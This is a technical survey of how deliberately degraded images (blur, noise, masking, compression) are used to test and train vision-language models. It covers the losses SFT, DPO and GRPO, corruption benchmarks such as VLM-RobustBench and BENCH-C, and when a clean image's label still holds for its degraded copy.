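# Controlled degradations as a training signal for vision-language models

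## Controlled degradations and the training methods that use them

A controlled degradation is deliberate, adjustable damage to an input, such as blur, noise or a masked region, that leaves the rest of the task unchanged. With vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, researchers usually damage the image and keep the question fixed, so any systematic change in the model's answers must come from the damage. They use pairs of clean and damaged images to test models, to enlarge training sets, and to derive a training signal from the difference in a model's behaviour on the two images.

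Some methods train a model to give the same output for an image and its degraded copy, some train it to give different outputs, and some train it to report less confidence when the image is worse. Knowing how a VLM takes in an image helps explain what each method requires of the model.

### From pixels to tokens

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and the projector converts them into the format the language model accepts. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the question and generates an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word in text, or a vector representing a region of the image. In the notation of *ConvCue* (2026), a paper on improving the encoder's features, the encoder computes $X = E_v(I)$, which contains $N$ vectors for image $I$. The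 projector computes $Z = P(X)$, which contains $M$ vectors of the same dimension as the language model's word embeddings. $M$ can be smaller than $N$ because many projectors merge neighbouring vectors.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out how Google's Gemma 3 converts an image into visual tokens. The encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token corresponds to a block of 56 × 56 pixels, although the encoder has already mixed in context from elsewhere in the image. A small price tag in the corner of a photograph may occupy one or two tokens.

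In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, a small two-layer network merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained this merger on about 67 billion tokens with the encoder and language model frozen, then trained all the parts together. The model also adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. A few models have no separate encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces this "native" line back to Fuyu and EVE, which feed image patches straight into the language model.

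Damage to the pixels can alter every visual token, but only some of those changes matter for a given answer. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly from a clean photo and wrongly from a degraded one. They ran the degraded photo again, replacing chosen image tokens with their values from the clean run. In four models with encoders, restoring the 12 to 23 most influential encoder tokens recovered half of what restoring the full set recovered. Matching that with randomly chosen tokens took four to fifteen times as many. Past a certain layer of the language model, which varied from model to model, restoring the image tokens mostly failed to recover the correct answer, while restoring the text positions increasingly succeeded. By that depth the model has apparently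 copied what it needs from the image into its processing of the question. The experiment ranked tokens by their effect on the answer, not by what they depict, so it doesn't show whether the influential tokens for a price tag are the ones covering the digits, as one would expect.

### The degradation operator

A degradation operator $T_s$ is a function that damages an image $I$ in a known way at severity $s$, where $s = 0$ leaves the image unchanged. The original image $I$ is called the clean view, and $T_s(I)$ is called the degraded view. Both are paired with the same question $q$.

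Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and severity sets the width of the neighbourhood. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, a study of medical VLMs, use a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation in pixels depends on $s$. Their noise operator adds a random value to each pixel and clips the result to the valid range:

$$T_s(I) = \mathrm{clip}(I + c_s\,\varepsilon,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

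where $c_s$ is the noise level at severity $s$. A variant in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a paper on whether visual benchmarks need vision, blends the image with a noise image $N$ as $(1-p)I + pN$, so that at $p = 1$ nothing of the original remains. For compression, the researcher saves the image as a JPEG at low quality and decodes it again, as in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026). Patch masking multiplies the image by a grid of zeros and ones, $T_s(I) = m_s \odot I$, with severity setting the fraction of patches that turn black.

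Degradations can also be combined. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) blurs images of rendered arithmetic problems with a radius of 1 at a mild level. At the harshest level, it increases the radius to 3, adds noise and reduces contrast.

Severity levels rank degradations only within a single operator. Hao and Floresca use a shared scale from 0 to 14 for noise and blur, with an all-black image at the top, but they caution that the scale does not equate noise magnitude with blur width. Noise is also random, so two draws at the same level give different images. *Which Source Wins?* therefore fixes the random seed for each image so that every model receives identical pixels.

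None of these operators takes the model into account, which separates them from adversarial perturbations, small changes that an attacker optimises to make one particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the distinction formally. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with label $y$, and a set $C$ of everyday corruptions weighted by how often they occur, corruption robustness is an average:

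$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big].$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all perturbations $\delta$ within a small budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}(f(x + \delta) = y).$$

The blur applied in an average-case test could come from a shaky hand, but no camera produces the faint adversarial pattern that makes one model misread a sharp digit. A small adversarial perturbation also usually leaves the image legible to a person, whereas heavy blur removes the information for everyone.

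### A price tag in five versions

Suppose a photograph shows a price tag reading 37, and the question is "What is the price?" A researcher blurs the photo in four steps. At $s = 1$ and $s = 2$ the digits lose their crisp edges but anyone can read them. At $s = 3$ the 7 could be a 1. At $s = 4$ the tag is a grey smudge. (The example and the model outputs that go with it are invented.)

The simplest use of these five images is to test a model. The researcher asks the question about each image and records the answers, perhaps 37, 37, 37, 31 and 29. This measures the model's behavior without changing its weights. Corruption benchmarks do this on a large scale. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), for example, applies 49 kinds of alteration to the images and keeps the text prompts fixed.

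Augmentation adds the blurred copies to the training set. The researcher adds the image at $s = 2$ with the label 37, and the model trains on it like any other example. The method doesn't need to pair the clean and blurred photos, but it does depend on the label still being right for the blurred one. Some methods that train on degraded copies also use the clean photo. *CLEAR* (2026), which works with models that can also generate images, draws its training degradations from 16 types of corruption at three intensities. Its losses use the clean image as the target for the model's internal reconstruction of the degraded one.

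A third possibility is to run the model on both views and train on a comparison of the outputs. Suppose the model gives "37" a probability of 0.9 on the sharp photo and 0.6 on the one at $s = 3$. Training can push this drop of 0.3 up or down, and computing it takes no human label because the sharp photo serves as the reference. The designer of the method has to decide which direction is right, since the two photos don't determine it.

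### Four formulas

Training methods for language models treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid I, q)$ over responses $y$ given the image $I$ and question $q$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a reference answer and raises its probability. The loss, which training minimises, is

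$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}).$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the model scores the fixed reference answer token by token instead of generating its own, a procedure known as teacher forcing. If the answer "37" is one token with probability 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and at probability 0.9 it falls to 0.11. Training raises the probability of the reference answer whatever the image shows, so a blurred tag labeled 37 pushes the model toward "37" at $s = 4$ just as it does at $s = 1$.

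To compare two outputs, most methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Suppose the model gives "37" and "31" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean view, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the blurred view. The divergence is then 0.23 from clean to blurred and 0.31 from blurred to clean, so a method has to specify the order. Used as a penalty, the KL divergence pushes the two distributions together, and with its sign reversed it pushes them apart. Most of the methods that follow also use it to keep the trained model close to a frozen copy of its earlier self, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

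Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. For an image and a question the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid I, q)}\right),$$

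averaged over all pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model restrains the policy. DPO rewards the model for raising the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises the rejected one. With "37" chosen and "31" rejected, training starts at a loss of 0.69, because policy and reference are identical. If the policy then doubles the probability of "37" and halves that of "31", the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight in each update.

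The loss comes out of a short derivation, one step of which matters for degraded images. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, to maximise a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy for that goal is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta \log Z,$$

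where $Z$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt and is too expensive to compute. It cancels when the two responses share a prompt. Some multimodal methods, among them that of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, also build pairs the other way round: they keep the answer and change the image, so that "37" should be more probable given the real photo than given an altered one. The image is part of the prompt, so $Z$ generally differs between the two sides and no longer cancels. Such losses borrow DPO's form without inheriting its derivation. They may still work well, but that has to come from experiments.

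Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dispenses with prepared pairs. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training language models on mathematics. The policy samples a group of $G$ complete responses, called rollouts, to the same question, and a checker or reward model scores each one. The advantage of rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

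Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, so GRPO rewards a response for scoring better than the model's other attempts at the same question. The original version also clips large updates and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Some later work leaves out the KL penalty, including *NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which trains VLMs on rollouts from clean and distorted images.

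In a group of eight rollouts on the price tag, each rollout earns a reward of 1 for "37" and 0 for anything else. If six are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact relationship for right-or-wrong rewards. With $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This number also scales the update, so the update is largest when half the rollouts are correct. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that a group is all right or all wrong is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

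That formula suggests one reason to blur the tag during reinforcement learning. A model that reads the sharp photo correctly 99% of the time produces a unanimous group of eight in 92% of cases, so almost all of that computation is wasted. If blur lowers its success rate to 60%, fewer than 2% of groups are unanimous. Too much blur also wastes computation, because the groups become unanimously wrong. A mixed group guarantees an update, but the update may not reward careful reading. At $s = 4$ the occasional "37" is a lucky guess, and GRPO reinforces it just as it would a careful reading.

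The division by the standard deviation is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies it as a source of bias because it weights questions differently by difficulty. When a group's answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. The Dr. GRPO variant drops the division and only subtracts the mean. Since blur changes a question's difficulty, whether to divide also affects how much each blur severity counts in training.

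### Same, different, less confident

With these tools a designer can write down any of three relations between the output for $I$ and the output for $T_s(I)$.

The oldest relation is sameness, under which the model should answer 37 however blurred the tag is. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe work from 2016 in which Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning an image classifier on noisy images could make it underfit. Zheng's group instead trained the classifier's output distribution on the noisy image to match the one on the clean image. In the terms above, this means training the divergence between the two to be small. Ordinary augmentation encourages the same match indirectly, by giving both views the same label.

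Some methods train a model to produce different outputs for clean and damaged images, and treat the difference as a sign that the model used the image. If a model answers "37" just as readily when a mask covers the price tag, the answer is coming from somewhere else, such as the wording of the question or the prices common in its training data. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), for example, adds a term to GRPO that encourages responses to depend on the visual input.

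The remaining relation concerns confidence, and leaves open which answer the model gives. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, have the model state a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer. They write $c^{(0)}$ for its confidence on the clean view and $c^{(s)}$ for that on the degraded view, and penalise

$$\max\big(0,\ c^{(s)} - c^{(0)} + m + \alpha s\big),$$

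where $m$ is a minimum gap and $\alpha$ widens the gap as severity rises. With $m = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$ on their scale from 0 to 1, confidence has to fall by 0.15. A model that goes from 0.95 to 0.90 pays a penalty of 0.10. Because $m$ is positive, the loss requires some drop even for blur so light that it costs the model no accuracy at all, and there a well-calibrated model would have no reason to lower its confidence.

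The three relations can conflict on the same pair of photographs. The digits are still legible at $s = 2$, so a loss that requires a different output penalises a correct reading. A loss that requires the same output trains the model to state a price it cannot see at $s = 4$, where the digits are gone.

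## Evaluation: measuring how a model changes under degradation

Before training a model towards any of these relations, a researcher needs to know how its answers already change as the image gets worse. The usual way of measuring this comes from image classification. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities each to validation photos from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. For each corruption $c$ they add up the error rates $E$ of a classifier $f$ over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick:

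$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty, since fog hides more than a change in brightness does. But a classifier can lower its mCE by making fewer mistakes overall, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 77% and a relative mCE of 105%. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but its error rate rose slightly more than AlexNet's between clean images and damaged ones.

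VLMs can often pick the right answer without the image. A model that ignores the image will score the same on clean and blurred copies, and so appear perfectly robust to blur.

### Comparing the damage with the benefit of seeing

VLM-RobustBench, published in March 2026, deals with this by including a test without images. Saxena and colleagues ran 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Of the benchmark's 49 alterations, 42 come in low, mid and high severity, and seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which tests general perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which contains professional-level problems with ten options. The paper averages results over the nine models that answer directly and reports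 separate results for the two "thinking" models, which reason at length first.

Three quantities carry most of the analysis. For alteration $k$ at severity $s$, the accuracy drop is

$$\Delta_{k,s} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{k,s}.$$

The visual gain is the accuracy that the image adds over the question alone, where $\varnothing$ stands for no image:

$$\mathrm{VG} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}.$$

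Relative corruption error divides one by the other:

$$\mathrm{RCE}_{k,s} = \frac{\Delta_{k,s}}{\mathrm{VG}} \times 100\%.$$

At 0% the damage costs nothing, and at 100% the damaged image is worth no more than a missing one.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B show how the three fit together.

| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct answers | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 90.2 | 35.2 |
| Accuracy without image (%) | 42.0 | 23.8 |
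| Visual gain (points) | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Worst drop (points) | 30.2 | 9.0 |
| RCE at the worst drop | 63% | 79% |
| Mean RCE over 133 settings | 5.2% | 4.7% |

On MMBench, the worst setting lowers the model's score from 90.2% to 60.0%. The same model scores 42% without the images, so it lost 30.2 of the 48.2 points it gained from seeing them, or 63%. On MMMU-Pro, the worst drop is only 9 points, but seeing the images added just 11.4. The wording of the MMMU-Pro questions and options evidently reveals a lot about the answers, since the model scores well above the 10% or so expected from random guessing among ten options, even without the images.

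The average loss is far smaller than the worst one. A mean RCE of 5.2% on MMBench is a loss of about 2.5 points, so most settings barely affect this model's accuracy, while a few reduce it sharply. A low RCE is not always a good sign. Molmo2-8B has a mean RCE of 1.0% on MMMU-Pro, but it answers only 31% of questions correctly with clean images, 7 points more than without them.

Longer reasoning doesn't make up for a degraded image. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scores 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro questions, almost 15 points above the version that answers directly. Under the most damaging resampling, the thinking version scores 26.9% and the direct version scores 26.3%.

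### How much of a drop is chance

These scores would have been somewhat different on another sample of questions. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 2 points when $p = 0.35$ and $n = 532$. The standard error for MMMU-Pro may be larger, because the published scores and drops come in steps of about 0.31 points, which fits 324 scored questions rather than 532. With 324 questions, it would be 2.7 points.

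A drop compares the same questions with and without damage, which removes some of this noise. What matters is how many answers change. Saxena and colleagues split each drop into harmful flips, from right to wrong, and helpful flips, from wrong to right:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Flip}^{+} - \mathrm{Flip}^{-}.$$

The standard error of the drop is then $\sqrt{(\mathrm{Flip}^{+} + \mathrm{Flip}^{-} - \Delta^2)/n}$. At high severity on MMMU-Pro, an average of 4.5% of answers flip to wrong and 2.8% flip to right. At these rates, the drop for one model under one corruption is 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, or 1.5 if only 324 questions count. Many of the smaller MMMU-Pro drops are therefore indistinguishable from zero. The 30-point loss on MMBench has a standard error under 2 points, so it is clearly distinguishable from zero.

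This bears on one of the benchmark's more dramatic results, in which two corruptions push Qwen3-VL-4B past an RCE of 100% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues call these corruptions "truly adversarial", but the drop is 7.4 points against a visual gain of 7.1, a difference of one or two questions.

Smaller tests are even less reliable. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026), a study of compressed models, blurred 100 images on which two VLMs had both answered correctly. Each model lost 3 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7. Starting from questions the models got right also biases the result, because answers can then change only from right to wrong.

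### Severity and difficulty

Severe damage of one kind often lowers a model's score less than mild damage of another kind. On MMBench, glass blur at its lowest level, which distorts an image the way frosted glass does, lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average. Cutting the brightness to a tenth, the highest level, lowered them by 1.6. The brightness figure is uncertain because a separate breakdown gives a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen models alone, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The evidence from JPEG compression is less doubtful. At quality 20, also the highest level, scores fell by 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models.

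Some of this mismatch is expected, since severity levels rank damage only within a single operator. Severity predicts difficulty better within an operator, where its rank correlation with accuracy drop averages 0.71 on MMBench. Mean RCE on MMBench also rises with severity, from 1.6% at low to 4.0% at mid and 9.7% at high.

On MMMU-Pro the correlation is only 0.34, and in 56% of cases a milder level did more harm than the next one up. Saxena and colleagues argue that these reversals reflect real model behaviour because they fixed the random seed for every image. A fixed seed makes the run repeatable, but the results still depend on which questions happened to be sampled, and a reversal counts even when it rests on a single question. When most drops are close to zero, many will be in the wrong order by chance.

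Glass blur is a better-supported exception. The loss for the Qwen models on MMBench shrinks from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points as severity rises, and the InternVL models show the same pattern. The only parameter the benchmark lists for this corruption is the width of the blur. Perhaps a wider blur smooths over the displaced pixels, making the image look worse to a person but easier for the model, though nobody appears to have tested this.

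Changes that resample or bend the image do the most harm. A resampling operation called "upsample", at a scale factor of six, was the worst setting on MMBench for all 11 models and lowered their scores by 26 to 34 points. The strongest elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions, lowered the scores of the nine direct-answer models by 23 to 29 points. On MMBench, there were 58 cases in which an alteration lowered the score of one of those nine models by more than 10 points, and 38 of them involved resampling or geometric changes.

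Saxena and colleagues suspect that the ranking comes from the way encoders cut images into patches. Noise and compression leave edges and shapes where they were, while warping and interpolation change what a typical patch looks like. The explanation fits the ranking, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it.

Simple flips also lower scores by a surprising amount. Turning the image upside down reduces the MMBench score by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions do at their highest level, and a mirror flip reduces it by 6.9. Part of that loss may come from the scoring. If a question asks which of two objects is on the left, the mirror flip changes the correct answer, but the benchmark still scores answers against the original one.

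A training method that scales its loss with the severity setting, or raises severity step by step as a curriculum, therefore requires a measurement of how much each step actually lowers the model's performance.

### What accuracy hides

Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, for example if 5% of answers go from right to wrong and another 5% go from wrong to right. It also doesn't show when the model gives the same answer with less confidence.

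To measure more than final answers, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test set called BENCH-C. They selected 849 of 4,000 multiple-choice questions, favouring those on which three small VLMs changed their answers as severity rose and those unlike the ones already chosen. Applying 19 corruptions at five severities gives 80,655 damaged versions. For each one, they recorded the probability that a model gave to every answer option and compared these probabilities with those for the clean image.

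Their comparison uses two numbers. The first is the normalised entropy $S$ of the option probabilities, which is 0 when the model puts everything on one option and 1 when it spreads its bets evenly. The second, $C$, is the gap between the model's top probability and whether its top answer is right, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. A correct answer at 0.9 has a gap of 0.1, and a wrong one at 0.9 has a gap of 0.9. Writing $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ for the changes from clean to damaged, and $[x]_+$ for $\max(0, x)$, the Robustness Alignment Score is

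$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+.$$

The middle term adds a penalty when the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy widens and the model becomes more certain. The last term subtracts an amount when the gap narrows but the model becomes less certain.

In the price tag example, the model can answer only "37" or "31". It gives "37" a probability of 0.9 on the clean photo and 0.6 on a blurred copy. Accuracy doesn't change, but the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4, so the RAS is −0.3. If the blur instead leads the model to answer "31" with a probability of 0.95, the gap grows by 0.85, the penalty for overconfidence adds about 0.16, and the RAS is about −1.0.

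Across 13 models, 77% of the answers that were right on the clean image stayed right on the damaged one. For these answers, the probability of the correct option fell by about 2 percentage points on average. The large shifts in probability came with changed answers. Of all the pairs, 12.0% went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points.

Mild damage can raise accuracy if it corrects even slightly more answers than it spoils. Sui and colleagues found cases where accuracy rose while the option probabilities became less reliable overall, and they warn against reading such gains as robustness. They also found that both the benefit to initially wrong answers and the harm to initially right ones grow with severity, and that the harm is larger. This pattern would be expected if heavy damage changes answers regardless of whether they are right, because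 a wrong answer that changes has some chance of becoming right.

VLM-RobustBench reports similar gains. Light Gaussian noise and small brightness changes raised MMBench accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is one or two questions. Qwen3-VL-4B did better on damaged than on clean MMMU-Pro images in 74% of the settings, and Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that it hardly uses the images there. Its clean score may also have been low by chance, which would favor the damaged images in all 133 comparisons because they share that score.

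BENCH-C's questions were chosen for their sensitivity to damage, so its percentages don't show how common these failures are in ordinary use. The models' probabilities aren't reliable measures of confidence. Erol found that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mean confidence of 0.999 on a set of open questions but answered 56% of them correctly. Sui and colleagues therefore compare each model only with itself.

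The scoring rule also counts any loss of confidence in a correct answer as harm, even when the digits are too degraded to read and the model should be less confident. When a wrong answer becomes less confident, the RAS goes up, but the last term reduces the increase because the model has become less certain. A researcher who wants a model to hedge on bad images should look at $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ separately rather than rely on the combined score.

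### Removing the evidence

The no-image test shows how much a model gains from pictures in general, but not whether a given answer depends on the part of the picture the question is about. *Seeing without Looking* examines this by removing more and more of the evidence, mainly on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

Qwen3-VL-8B answers 97% of the POPE questions correctly with the full image and 50% without it, the rate expected from guessing. With three quarters of the image blacked out, it still answers 78% correctly. The paper concludes from results like this that accuracy is a poor measure of visual grounding. That conclusion is slightly hasty, since the object may lie in the visible quarter, and seeing part of an object, such as the wheel of a bus, can be enough to identify it.

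Covering the object itself is a better test. The researchers took images containing the object and blacked out only its pixels. When asked whether the object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B said "yes" 99% of the time before the masking and 94% after. When they covered the whole rectangle around the object, the rate fell to 84%. The rate fell further for other models, with Qwen3-VL-4B dropping from 93% to 44% when the rectangle was covered.

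The gap between the two masks points to a flaw in the first. Blacking out an object's pixels leaves its outline visible, and a model can use the outline to help identify the object. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Response Wide Shut?* that LLaVA-NEXT, an older VLM, named 67.5% of objects correctly in ordinary photos and still named 41% correctly when each object was a silhouette against its original background.

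Using an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated avoids the outline problem and makes "no" the correct answer. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. If the generator replaced the object successfully, these answers must come from the rest of the scene or from a general tendency to answer "yes". This is the paper's strongest evidence that models answer from context.

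The paper also tracks the margin $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$. It shrinks under every one of these interventions but often stays positive, so the model still answers "yes", only with less confidence. Giving the models an "unknown" option helped only some of them. Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose it, however bad the image. Under heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, but neither ever chose it when the image was missing. An option to abstain is evidently not enough, which is one reason to train confidence directly.

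### Robust answers from fragile features

A model's answers can also remain stable because the model was already making poor use of the image. Chandhok and colleagues looked for this by measuring what information is available at each stage of a VLM. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the object's class from the model's internal features, on the output of the vision encoder and again after the projector. They compared the probes' predictions with the model's written answers on Pascal VOC photos with added noise, blur or snow.

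In LLaVA-1.5, damage lowered the encoder probe's accuracy by 6.0 points, from 96.8% to 90.8%, but lowered the accuracy of the written answers by only 2.8 points, from 90.2% to 87.4%. BLIP-2 is the extreme case, because its answers stayed at 38% even though its encoder probe fell by 2.8 points. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the answers only appear robust. The language model wasn't making full use of the visual features, so its answers suffered less when the features got worse.

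For BLIP-2 this reading is hard to avoid. The gap is much smaller for LLaVA-NEXT, the most recent model tested, which loses 7.6 points in the encoder probe and 6.8 in the answers. If the probes were trained only on clean features, some of their loss may also come from their own failure to handle degraded features, even though the information is still present in a form the language model can use. All the models tested are several generations old.

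Training a model to give the same answer on clean and damaged images can succeed by making the model better at interpreting damaged images or by making it rely less on images. Either way, the accuracy drop between clean and damaged images shrinks. Visual gain helps to tell the two apart, because a model that relies less on images also gains less from a clean one.

### Corruptions kept out of training

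ImageNet-C was meant to test how a classifier handles corruptions it has not been trained on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the benchmark's corruptions. If a network is trained on motion blur, testing it on motion blur shows only whether it learned to handle that corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report that Vasiljevic and colleagues found in 2016 that fine-tuning networks on one type of blur was not enough for them to handle other types.

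The remedy is to train on one set of corruptions and test on a separate set. Tuning needs a third set, because choosing the best of twenty training runs by their test scores also fits the method to the test. ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and colour saturation changes.

Operators with different names can still produce similar images, as speckle noise and Gaussian noise do. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured the distance between training augmentations and test corruptions in a feature space and found that performance closely tracked their similarity. Several augmentation methods that had done well on ImageNet-C did markedly worse on corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Some of the progress on the benchmark had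 therefore come from training on augmentations that resembled its corruptions.

With VLMs, the problem starts in pretraining, because their encoders learn from web images, many of which are blurry, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public dataset of web images, and easily found counterparts to the ImageNet-C corruptions. A model trained on such data may score well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar corruptions. The paper's replacement benchmark uses six distortions that hardly ever occur naturally, including mosaics built from other pictures, bent vertical lines and a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

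Li and colleagues give two kinds of numerical evidence that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's. First, models that score close together near the top on ImageNet-C score much lower on LAION-C and spread out widely. These scores alone prove little, since the hardest levels were tuned until either people or a standard model did no better than chance, and a distortion can be hard without being new. Second, and more directly, LAION-C lies about 70 units from LAION's images when image features are compared, while ImageNet-C lies about 40 units away. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on LAION-C, so strong recognition under damage doesn't depend entirely on having seen that damage before.

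Artificial distortions, such as a mosaic of other pictures laid over a receipt, don't occur in ordinary photographs, so a model that handles them well may not handle a dirty lens. They also stop being new to models once developers train on them. This will happen to parts of VLM-RobustBench if developers follow its advice to train on resampling, elastic distortion and flips.

A practical way to test a method that trains on degraded images is to use operators from a different family. If training used noise and blur, the test should include resampling and geometric changes, which also cause the largest performance drops in current VLMs. Results on seen and unseen corruptions should be reported separately, as they are for ROMA, a reinforcement-learning method. A gain only on seen corruptions may still be useful to someone whose cameras produce the kind of blur used in training.

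## What counts as a correct answer to a degraded image

Corruption benchmarks usually score a model's answer to a damaged image against the label of the clean one. Augmentation makes the same choice during training when it gives the old label to the new image. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. The operator leaves the true answer to the question unchanged, a property known as label preservation.
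2. The degraded image still contains enough evidence to find that answer.
3. The model should therefore answer as it would on the clean image.

Blur preserves the label, since a shop that charges 37 still charges 37 however bad the photo is, but it can remove the evidence needed to read the price. A mirror flip keeps all the evidence but can change the correct label from "left" to "right".

Even when the correct answer and the evidence for it both survive the degradation, the model should not always respond as it did to the clean photo. If 37 is still the best answer but the evidence leaves real doubt, the model should keep its answer and lower its confidence. If it misread the clean photo as 31, giving the same answer again repeats the mistake. Augmentation avoids this problem by using human labels, but a method that uses the model's own output on the clean photo as its target does not.

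Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a paper on image classifiers, have a useful notation for this. Their labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$ stands for human judgement. It gives every image its true label, or the symbol $\bot$ if people could not label it. For a VLM the oracle also needs the question, and keeping the old label is right when

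$$\mathcal{O}(T_s(I), q) = \mathcal{O}(I, q).$$

The condition fails if the oracle returns a different answer or $\bot$. It depends on $q$, so we can't call an operator label-preserving without knowing the questions.

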